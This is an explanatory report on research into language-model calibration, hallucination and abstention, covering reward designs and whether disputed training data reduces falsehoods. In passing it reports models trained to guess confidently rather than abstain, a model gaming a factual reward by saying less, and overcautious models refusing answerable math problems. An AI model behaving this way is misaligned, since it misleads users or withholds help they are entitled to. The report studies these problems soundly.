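Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were formatted the right way. For open questions, the researchers had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that the answer was correct. They also trained models to predict whether they knew an answer before proposing one. The skill partly carried over to new kinds of tasks, but the predicted probabilities were less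 reliable there.

OpenAI's 2023 "GPT-4 Technical Report" compares the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much weaker after post-training.

Calibration is easy to study on multiple-choice questions because the whole answer is a single token, such as "B". On an open question, a model may divide its probability between several wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore measured calibration over meanings. They sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped those that gave the same answer, and used the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence, as in SimpleQA.

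The study included more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and the factual question sets TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

They explain this much as Kalai and colleagues do, arguing that pretraining removes miscalibration that is easy to correct. The argument applies to whole answers only if the model can work out, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer.

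That condition holds for naming the capital of France but not for doing a long calculation. Base models that reasoned step by step through math problems were indeed poorly calibrated, because they were underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but they gave it much less often than its accuracy warranted.

The argument also assumes that the questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues note that TruthfulQA, with its questions about common misconceptions, doesn't meet this condition, so a base model may be badly calibrated on it.

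### Whether more data improves calibration

Across base models that answered directly, Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale (parameters, computation and data combined) because developers often don't publish those figures. By contrast, earlier studies had found that calibration improved with scale on multiple-choice questions.

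If this result holds for data, training on more text raises a base model's accuracy and confidence together. Suppose a model is 30% confident in each of its answers to 100 questions and gets 30 right. After more training, it is 60% confident in each and gets 60 right. It is calibrated both times, and if it answers every question, its errors fall from 70 to 40. This supports the optimistic view, but the errors fall because the model recalls more, while its calibration stays the same.

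Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model can tell which questions to skip. A model that is 50% confident on every question and right on half of them is perfectly calibrated, but has no reason to abstain on one question more than another. A model that is certain on half the questions and has no confidence on the rest can be just as accurate and well calibrated, and it could avoid every error by abstaining on the second half. Calibration error alone can't show whether extra data moves a model towards the second pattern.

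*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) examined whole passages instead of answers. It compared how unpredictable a model's own text is with how well the model predicts human text. The two should match in a calibrated model, but earlier work had found that generated text becomes more unpredictable as it gets longer. In models with up to 70 billion parameters, the mismatch on two text datasets was roughly proportional to size^(−0.05), so it would be only about 11% smaller in a model ten times larger.

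The paper relates this slow improvement to rare words. In a simplified theoretical model, the probability of generating a rare token falls as the number of training examples grows, at a rate similar to the trend measured across model sizes. This is a reason to expect more data to help slowly too. But neither study measured how calibration changes when a model of fixed size is trained on more text, so the effect of data alone remains an inference.

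### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Developers can also add facts during post-training, but this can make a model worse at recalling what it learned before. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using a base version of Google's PaLM 2. They first asked the model each factual question many times, with ten different sets of examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly, and 36% of the facts in their collection were unknown.

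They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The more unknown facts it learned, the worse it did on questions about other facts.

The table shows the results for three of the training sets. "Reliable facts" are test questions that the base model answered correctly with every set of examples when it always chose the most probable next token.

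| Facts used in fine-tuning | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 passes | Reliable facts, early stop | Reliable facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recalled before | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes recalled before | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes through the unknown facts, the model answered only 56% of the reliable facts correctly. Stopping training at its best point, usually after five to ten passes, prevented most of the damage, and so did removing the unknown facts. Facts that the model had recalled only sometimes were the most useful to train on. They improved its recall of other facts of the same kind.

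Gekhman and colleagues used accuracy as a proxy for hallucination and didn't count abstentions. But they trained the model to answer every question, so most of the drop in accuracy probably came from wrong answers rather than abstentions. The experiment covers one model and short questions. A developer who fine-tunes briefly may see little harm.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes later research that helps explain the effect. When a fine-tuned model gets an unfamiliar question, it tends to imitate the replies it learned for unfamiliar questions in training. If those replies were specific names and dates, it produces a specific name or date. Training the model to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" may therefore reduce the effect.

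### Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. The usual score for a factual or math question is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which favours guessing over abstaining (see the section on scoring rules).

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts. The researchers supplied background paragraphs but sometimes withheld the relevant ones. When testing the model, they also asked it to state its confidence in each answer. Training raised accuracy from 40% to 63%. After training, the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.37. A model that stated 100% confidence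 in every answer and was right 63% of the time would have the same error.

The reward made the model more accurate at its training task. On six other tests, accuracy barely changed (from 53% to 54%), but calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46, and the trained model's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

The base model's stated confidence was also poorly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.53 on HotpotQA. This doesn't contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, who measured how often each answer appeared in repeated samples. A base model can produce answers in well-calibrated proportions and still be bad at expressing its confidence as a number.

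Other kinds of post-training have different effects. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B that share the same pretraining. The version trained with direct preference optimization, the method used in PretrainRL, was much worse calibrated than both the base model and a version fine-tuned only on example replies. Their theory predicts this difference, because fine-tuning on examples uses the same next-token objective as pretraining.

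Developers can largely reverse the damage to calibration with further fine-tuning. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) used this method to reduce a preference-trained model's calibration error from 0.195 to 0.024. Training only for calibration brought the error almost to zero, but the model's accuracy dropped to 25%, the level of random guessing.

Rewarding only right answers can also remove abstention. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 math problems, then gave them unanswerable questions. One question gave the average of the numbers left on a blackboard after one number was erased, but the starting point of the sequence had been removed from the question. A model trained in the usual way assumed there had been 18 numbers and answered 37.

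After this training, the models abstained on between 0% and 16% of unanswerable questions, depending on the model and the test. Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a point for "I don't know" on those. On a test of unanswerable factual questions, abstention rose from 1% to 94% for the Qwen2.5-7B base model and from 1% to 70% for Llama 3.1 8B. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 35%.

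The training also lowered accuracy on some answerable math problems. The four models lost between 3 and 10 points on a set of recent competition problems, but little or nothing on most of the easier tests. The abstention results come from questions that have no answer, so they don't show whether a model would abstain when asked for an ordinary fact it doesn't know. About 13% of the unanswerable problems that Shi and colleagues checked by hand were faulty.

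In 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini gave more false answers than the older o1 on PersonQA, its test of facts about public figures. The increase wasn't permanent, since GPT-5-mini later made far fewer errors than o4-mini on SimpleQA. Neither comparison isolated the effect of reinforcement learning, so the controlled experiments are better evidence about what causes such increases.

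### A reward that separates errors from abstentions

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a three-level reward with a two-level one. The three-level reward gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The two-level reward gives −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers.

1. The model generates a group of replies to the same question.
2. Another language model grades each reply, which determines its reward.
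3. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the reply's advantage.
4. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Consider a group of four replies, one of which is an abstention. The table shows its advantage under each reward.

| Other three replies | Two-level reward | Three-level reward |
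|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 0 | +1.7 |
| One right, two wrong | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| All right | −1.7 | −1.7 |

If the other replies are all wrong, the two-level reward gives all four the same score, so the model learns nothing from them, while the three-level reward encourages the abstention. If the other replies are all right, both rewards discourage abstaining, because the model evidently can answer the question. The three-level reward favours abstaining when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, which matches the 50% threshold set by a penalty of one point per error.

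Wei and colleagues trained two models on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, then tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives the averages for the four tests when the models had to answer from memory. The hallucination rate in *TruthRL* is the error rate as defined here.

| Post-training | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B: error rate | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B: error rate |
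|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 22.7% | 61.4% | 32.1% | 53.1% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 21.3% | 78.7% | 24.8% | 75.2% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 9.8% | 11.3% | 19.9% | 33.5% |
| Two-level reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| Three-level reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 31.0% | 20.5% |

Both models had already been post-trained by their developers. Fine-tuning them on correct answers lowered their accuracy and eliminated abstentions, which fits the finding that training on unknown facts harms recall. The two-level reward raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points, but errors also rose by about 10 points because the models stopped abstaining.

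The three-level reward cut Llama's errors by more than half and lowered its accuracy by about one point. Qwen's errors fell by almost four fifths, but it lost four points of accuracy. These losses look larger in comparison with the two-level reward, which produced 10 more right answers per hundred questions in Qwen and nearly 6 more in Llama.

About two fifths of the answers that both models still gave were wrong. Under this reward, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, so the training doesn't target reliability much above 50%. A developer who wants more caution can raise the reward for abstaining. Raising it from 0 to +0.5 means that answering has the higher expected reward only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. In a test that supplied documents, this change cut Llama's errors on CRAG from 19.4% to 15.8%,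 but also cut its accuracy from 56.6% to 50.5%.

Fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know" is more likely than reinforcement learning to make it overly cautious. Wei and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned this way abstained on 91% of school math problems, while the model trained with the three-level reward solved 85% of them. Fine-tuning uses fixed examples of questions to abstain on, whereas reinforcement learning keeps adjusting to what the model can currently answer.

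Long replies need different rewards because they contain many claims. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a method that checks a reply against retrieved documents and rewards it only if it contains no false statements. This reduced hallucination more than the other methods tested, while a reward for general quality increased it in long replies. A model may also satisfy a factual reward by saying less. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this problem and suggests also rewarding the quality of the reply. It also reports that teaching a model to decline unanswerable questions didn't harm its performance on other tasks.

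### Training a model to state its confidence

A model can also warn users about doubtful answers without withholding them. Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, requires an answer and a stated confidence *q* between 0 and 1, with the reward

reward = c − (q − c)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts.

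Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. Claiming to be 100% sure earns 1 point if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.20. Stating 60% confidence earns 0.84 if the answer is right and −0.36 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.36, which is the highest average any stated confidence can earn.

The average reward for honest confidence is p², where *p* is the chance of being right, so the most likely answer always has the highest average reward. This isn't true of every scoring rule for forecasts. If the penalty were logarithmic, the honest answer in this example would score about −0.07 on average. The model would score higher, at 0, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

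The table compares RLCR with the ordinary reward, both starting from the Qwen2.5-7B base model and trained on HotpotQA.

| | Base model | Ordinary reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, six other tests | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other tests | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On the other tests, it halved the base model's calibration error but left a gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy, which is still large. These averages combine factual recall with math, science and common sense, so they don't establish how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy when it recalls rare facts.

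In a second experiment, on math, Damani and colleagues also trained a version of the model that first learned from 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This version was the best calibrated but became much less accurate on other kinds of tasks. The researchers suspect the preliminary fine-tuning made it forget some of what it had learned.

RLCR doesn't lower the error rate by itself, because the model still answers every question. It lowers the model's confidence in some wrong answers, so a user or a program can then discard answers below a chosen confidence threshold.

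### Reinforcement learning that improves recall

Post-training can also increase the number of right answers without teaching the model new facts. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer factual questions without reasoning first, and rewarded only right answers. They removed any test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions, so the models couldn't memorise the test answers during this training.

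| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo-2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

Reinforcement learning added 6 to 11 points here with no new pretraining text, while each doubling of the pretraining text added about 8 points on TriviaQA for Wu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it shows that low accuracy isn't always a sign of too little data. The method also worked on larger models, raising the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's accuracy on Natural Questions from 35% to 50%.

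Before training, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each question. Of the questions a model initially got wrong, training corrected about half of those with 9 to 16 right answers among the samples, but only 6–13% of those with none. With 256 attempts, the models found nearly as many right answers before training as after it. Training mainly made correct but improbable answers more probable, which would help with the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues identified.

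This also explains why reinforcement learning can help where fine-tuning on unknown facts does harm. Reinforcement learning strengthens right answers that the model already produces sometimes, while fine-tuning can train the model to give answers it has no basis for. In the same experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on the training questions improved results on most of the tests only slightly, if at all. Reinforcement learning did not clearly improve results on SimpleQA, where the models rarely produced a right answer to reinforce. For facts like these, a developer still needs better coverage in the training text, a larger model, or abstention.

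Yang and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results don't show that confident falsehoods became rarer. Their reward gave no credit for abstaining, and neither did Wei and colleagues' two-level reward, which raised both accuracy and errors. Combining better recall with a penalty for wrong answers would be a more direct way to reduce falsehoods.

### What released models show

When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues compared open-weight models of known size. Larger models were clearly more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, for example, had a better overall score than other models of similar or larger size. We would expect this if size mainly determines how many facts a model can recall and post-training mainly determines whether it guesses at the rest. But a larger model's hallucination rate is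 measured on a harder set of questions, because it answers more of the easier ones correctly, and this may hide some improvement.

Among the closed models, accuracy is a poor guide to errors. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracy, hallucination rates and scores. Claude 4.1 Opus's hallucination rate is also derived from its score of 4.8.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of right and wrong answers |
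|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 were equally accurate, but GPT-5 gave 10 more wrong answers per hundred questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained often and had by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four, but it also gave few correct answers, so the answers it did give were slightly more likely to be wrong than GPT-5's.

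For Claude Fable 5.2, which led the newer version of the test in December 2026, the accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 published by Artificial Analysis give

wrong answers = 79 − 67 = 12% of all questions

hallucination rate = 12 ÷ (100 − 79) = 57%

The published figures are rounded, so the true hallucination rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Only about 13% of the answers that were either right or wrong were wrong (12 of 91).

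Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 4%, so it gave wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions. But no model outside the Claude Fable 5.2 family scored above 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy was at most about 66%. Claude Fable 5.2 therefore gave at least 13 more right answers per hundred questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, and about 8 to 11 more wrong ones.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both accuracy and net score, whereas in April 2026 GPT-5.5 led only on accuracy. The two models took different versions of the test, so the gap between their accuracies, 57% and 79%, doesn't measure progress.

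These comparisons can't show how much of any difference comes from pretraining data, because the companies don't disclose enough about their training text, model sizes and post-training. Higher accuracy may come from reinforcement learning that improved recall. A model may also guess less because of a new reward, or because it better follows the test's instruction to admit when it doesn't know.

A model's scores also vary with the settings it runs in. Across Claude Fable 5.2's three best-scoring settings, accuracy ranged from 77% to 79% and net score from 64 to 67. A test that isolates the effect of data would therefore also have to give every model the same post-training and settings.

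## Whether the claim justifies acquiring more data

On the most suspicious view, the claim that more data reduces falsehoods mainly helps companies justify collecting text that belongs to other people. Evidence that such text improves models doesn't show that it reduces confident falsehoods, because a model can get better at translation or grammar without becoming more truthful. Even if the text did reduce falsehoods, that might not entitle a company to take it without its owners' consent.

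### What companies say about training data

OpenAI told a House of Lords inquiry into large language models that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials", because copyright covers nearly everything people write, from blog posts to scraps of code (PC Gamer, *OpenAI says it's 'impossible' to create ChatGPT without copyrighted content*). In its response to a British consultation on AI and copyright, OpenAI argued that the UK can lead in AI only if its policies recognise the "crucial role of data". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Meta have argued that training on unlicensed text is legal and necessary.

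These claims are about what it takes to build a capable model, and none of them mentions false answers. Court records show more fully why Meta wanted books. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), thirteen authors sued Meta in the US District Court for the Northern District of California for downloading their books from "shadow libraries" (online collections of pirated books) and training its Llama models on them. According to the court's order, books are valuable because they are long, consistent in style and well written, which helps a model handle long texts. The order doesn't give factual accuracy as a reason.

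Companies therefore seem to rely little on the narrower claim, that more data makes false answers rarer, when they argue publicly for access. This counts against the suspicious view of their motives, although the suspicion can still apply to the broader claim.

Meta's staff believed books would improve the company's models. In internal messages, one employee called books the "best resources we can think of", and another said it was "really important" to get them as soon as possible. Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. These remarks are better evidence of what the company believed than its statements to courts or legislators. They don't show that the belief was correct, or that anyone at Meta expected books to reduce falsehoods.

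### Essential together, negligible one by one

The critics' best evidence comes from the same lawsuit, where Meta also argued that each book was worth almost nothing. *This Is How Meta AI Staffers Deemed More Than 7 Million Books* (jmason, 2025) quotes a *Vanity Fair* article on Meta's court filings. One of the company's expert witnesses said a single book changed a model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, "a meaningless change no different from noise". Meta added that there could be no market for licences, because none of the authors' works had economic value "individually, as training data". The article compares this to an orchestra's board refusing to pay individual musicians.

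Critics can fairly say it is convenient for a company to call books as a whole essential when explaining why it needs them, but each book worthless when its author asks for money. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, stresses that Meta gave up on licensing and turned to pirate sources while its staff were praising books. Managing IP's *OpenAI must be denied free rein over copyright-protected works* objects that OpenAI, in its evidence to the House of Lords, seems to ask for free use of every work whose owner hasn't opted out.

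But both of Meta's factual claims can be true. Suppose each of 100,000 books adds 0.0001 points to a benchmark score. No experiment would detect the effect of one book, but all 100,000 would add 10 points. A limit of 0.06% per book is compatible with a large total effect or with none. Vincent, who has written about the figure and the value of data, connects the problem with collective bargaining, in which people negotiate as a group because none of them has much influence alone.

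Overlap between sources makes the value of a single work even harder to measure. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods for measuring a source's value. Leave-one-out trains a model with and without the source and compares the results. Suppose two books state a birthday that appears nowhere else, and one mention is enough for the model to learn it. Removing only one book changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives each a value of zero, although removing both would lose the fact. Data Shapley would give each book half the credit, because it averages a source's contribution over every combination of the other sources. But it requires training a separate model for every combination, which means more than a million models for 20 sources.

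*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar comparison to single facts from Wikipedia articles. The researchers retrain a model without an article, then compare the probabilities it gives to a correct answer and to plausible wrong ones. If the wrong answers are more probable, they class the fact as unique to the article. If the correct answer is still more probable, the model could infer it from other text. A source's unique facts are the best measure of its contribution to factual recall, but a general benchmark may contain very few of them.

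Meta's low estimate of each book's value doesn't show that books are useless or that there is nothing to license. If the collection has value, it could be licensed collectively. When a company gains from a claim, that is a reason to check it, and researchers have done so by training models with and without disputed sources.

### Adding Norwegian books and newspapers

In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian publishers demanded compensation for any use of their material in language models. The government asked the National Library to measure what the material was worth. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results from 17 models with 7 billion parameters each.

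The researchers built a base collection of 40 billion words and an extended one of 82 billion, which added books and newspapers controlled by publishers. They trained one model from scratch on each collection, and another on each starting from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English. Each of the four models processed about 256 billion tokens, which meant roughly three passes through the base collection or two through the extended one. The experiment therefore compares more distinct text with more repetition, at the same total amount of training.

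| Model | World knowledge | Fairness and truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, base | 41.1 | 53.5 |
| From scratch, extended | 43.4 | 51.0 |
| From Mistral 7B, base | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| From Mistral 7B, extended | 51.5 | 54.6 |
| Mistral 7B with no further training | 58.9 | 64.9 |

The extended collection raised factual knowledge scores by about two points in the models trained from scratch and lowered them by about two in those that started from Mistral. The combined score for fairness and truthfulness moved in the opposite direction each time. That score includes a test of social bias as well as a Norwegian version of TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, so it doesn't measure false answers alone.

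Mistral 7B scored highest in both columns before any training on the new text. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that the amount of earlier training may matter more than the quality or legal status of the text, or that Mistral had already been trained on similar material. Its developers haven't published enough about its training data to settle this.

Publishers' books and newspapers also made up only about 27 billion of the 42 billion added words. Most of the rest was web pages, code and foreign-language text, so even the two-point gain may not come from the disputed sources.

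To separate the effects of each source, the researchers continued training the from-scratch base model for 10,000 steps on different parts of the publishers' material. Newspapers raised the average result by 6.4% and nonfiction books raised it by 3.2%, while fiction lowered it by 1.4%. These figures average nine skills, most of which have little to do with facts. The newspaper model gained 20 points on Norwegian language and 11 on translation, more than its net gain across all nine skills combined. Its world knowledge score rose by less than half a point, and its score for fairness and truthfulness fell by more than five.

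With nonfiction books, world knowledge didn't change, and fairness and truthfulness rose by three points. The base model didn't get the same 10,000 extra steps on its own data, so some of these changes may come from the longer training. The study is good evidence that publishers' text helps a model write better Norwegian, but weak evidence that it improves its world knowledge. The study doesn't report abstentions or calibration.

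### Respecting opt-outs

Many websites use a robots.txt file to tell companies' software which pages not to copy. Fan and colleagues tested the effect of obeying these instructions. They removed every page whose site blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025 from the educational web collection FineWeb-Edu, which cut 8% of the tokens. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version. The training data for a third model also excluded 1,158 news publishers, which removed about another 4%.

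The average scores on ten general tests were 42.5 for the full collection, 42.8 with opt-outs respected and 42.6 with news removed as well. The second model's small lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous word refers to, on which it did five points better. Without that test, the full collection averages 41.4 and the second model 41.1, but neither difference is large enough to matter.

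One reason is that text spreads beyond the site that first published it. When the researchers respected opt-outs, the share of documents sharing a 50-token passage with the *New York Times* website fell only from 0.35% to 0.27%. Many of the remaining matches were republished articles. Blocking a crawler therefore removes much less of a newspaper's content than its owner might expect.

The researchers also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts in *New York Times* articles. The model trained on the full collection answered 28.9% correctly, compared with 27.5% for the one trained without opted-out text and 27.3% for the one trained without news. With 1,000 questions, a gap of 1.4 points could easily be chance. A fourth model, trained on permitted text first and on the full collection only for the last tenth of the run, scored lowest, at 26.9%. Questions about details of news stories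 may be too hard for a model of this size.

Medical text gave a clearer result. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text, then continued for another 100 billion tokens with or without medical pages from sites that had opted out. Adding those pages raised the score on PubMedQA, which draws on biomedical research, from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a set of health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens in total, the medical pages made almost no difference. Specialised sources may therefore become more useful once a model has learned what it can from the general web, although the gains are still small.

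The full collection also gave better results on questions containing altered facts designed to mislead a model. These questions test for falsehoods more directly, because a model that fails has accepted a false claim or rejected a true one. Fan and colleagues suggest that newspapers help models resist misleading claims. But they measured only how often a model chose the right label, not how confident it was or whether it would have abstained.

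### Training only on openly licensed text

A developer can go further and use only text whose owners have allowed reuse. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) collects eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. It includes recent research papers, government documents, court decisions, software and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. That is a wider choice than the one OpenAI described to the House of Lords when it said that restricting training to books and drawings more than a century old might make "an interesting experiment".

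In a controlled comparison, the researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. FineWeb, which contains unlicensed web text, gave the best results on most tests. The open text did better on the exam questions of MMLU and ARC, but worse on three commonsense tests. The researchers think the open text contains too little about everyday subjects such as hobbies and sport.

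They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Comma, on 1 trillion tokens. It beat older models of the same size and amount of training, including the first Llama, on more than half of the tests. A version trained on 2 trillion tokens was competitive with Llama 2, although they had to reuse some sources up to 16 times to reach that amount.

Comma is a counterexample to the claim that useful models need unlicensed text, but not to OpenAI's claim about leading models. Qwen3, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. Nobody knows how much of that lead came from unlicensed text, because the two models also differ in training method and amount of text. The Common Pile tests include no short-answer questions about rare facts, like those in SimpleQA, so they can't show whether models trained on openly licensed text know fewer rare facts, or whether Comma makes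 up answers when it doesn't know them.

### Books3 and less popular books

Books3 is a collection of about 196,000 pirated books, which Meta used to train Llama. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) tested whether commercial models recall the books in it better than other books. They chose up to 100 short passages from each of 12,916 books, of which 6,349 were in Books3. They hid one name in each passage and asked six models to supply it. People score about 0% on similar tasks, so a right answer usually means that the model was trained on the book or something close to it.

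Simply comparing a model's recall of books in Books3 with its recall of other books would be misleading, because whoever assembled the collection may have chosen books that people also discuss more online. The researchers therefore used publication year as what economists call an instrumental variable. Books3 contains many books from 2011 to 2014 and few from after 2018, apparently because the pirate library behind it was most active at certain times, so a book's publication year predicts whether it is in Books3. If the year affects recall only by affecting whether a book is included, differences in recall between years show the effect of inclusion.

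| Model | Average accuracy | Estimated gain from Books3, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 15% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 16% | 1.1 |
| Claude | 14% | 1.0 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 4% | 0.1 |

The estimate for the smallest model was indistinguishable from zero. For the other five, the gain was larger for books with few reviews on the website Goodreads. Jia and Nagaraj argue that a model can learn about a famous book from summaries and discussions, but may have no source for an obscure one except the book itself. This pattern fits the earlier evidence that models recall rare facts badly, and is the best reason here to think that a disputed collection supplies knowledge that other text doesn't. For the most popular books, however, the estimated effect was negative, which the researchers can't explain.

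The main weakness is the assumption about publication dates. Books from the early 2010s may also be discussed more online, or be more common in other pirate collections. The estimates hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for reviews and ratings, which partly answers this objection. The estimates may also be too low, because the researchers found the text of the comparison books in LibGen, another shadow library. If developers also trained on LibGen, their models saw many of the comparison books too.

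Sag's *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* raises the different objection that filling in a hidden name tests whether a model has memorised a source, and shows almost nothing about how well it summarises, translates or reasons. Sag is right that the result doesn't measure overall performance. The test is more relevant to the narrower question of factual recall, but supplying a character's name in a passage from a novel is still very different from answering a question a user might ask.

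### Whether disputed sources reduce confident falsehoods

None of these experiments measures how often a model states a falsehood when it is free to abstain. Jia and Nagaraj's prompt includes the instruction "You must make a guess, even if you are uncertain." Any gain in accuracy is therefore also a fall in errors, as in Smith and colleagues' test of scholarly references, but this might not hold if the model could abstain. The other studies mainly use tests with a fixed set of answers, which also leave no room to abstain.

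*Stacked from One* (2026) compares models trained with and without Books3 and reports worse perplexity without it. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it is an even less direct measure of false answers. The researchers suggest that books help because experts wrote them clearly and logically. Meta wanted books for similar reasons.

Experiments on individual facts give a better idea of when a source could help. *Rewriting History* (2025), which describes a method for changing a model's pretraining text, found that adding documents relevant to a fact generally helped models learn it, while removing them generally hindered learning. But models failed to learn some facts even after the researchers added documents, and learned others despite the removal.

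*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), a study of how knowledge passes between English and Persian, compared deleting the text that supported particular facts with a control that deleted a similar amount of text at random. Random deletion left accuracy almost unchanged as long as the factual evidence stayed in. The size of a source is therefore a poor guide to its value. A small medical archive could help more with medical questions than a huge collection of novels, but neither would help with a specific fact, such as a person's birthday, that it doesn't contain.

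A direct test would ask about facts that only the disputed source contains. Researchers would train one model with the source and one without it, give both the same post-training, and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. They would also need questions the source doesn't answer, to check whether learning part of a subject makes a model more willing to guess about the rest. Without such a test, the case for using disputed sources to reduce falsehoods depends on evidence about recall.

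### Looking facts up instead

A model can state a fact correctly without having stored it. In retrieval, a system searches a collection of documents when a user asks a question and adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt, and the model answers from them. The model still needs enough pretraining to read and write well, but its developer can add or correct a fact by changing the collection, without retraining the model.

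*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) takes this idea further by training models to depend less on stored facts. During pretraining, the researchers removed cues that tie text to particular people, places and things. When the search results contained the answer, these models scored 89.4 on a measure of answer quality, compared with 86.1 for ordinary ones. When the results didn't contain the answer and the models should have abstained, they scored 62.7, compared with 54.3. Storing fewer facts didn't stop these models from using evidence, and it seems to have made them less likely to fill gaps from memory. But with a score of 62.7 they still made many mistakes, so models that use retrieval still need to be good at abstaining.

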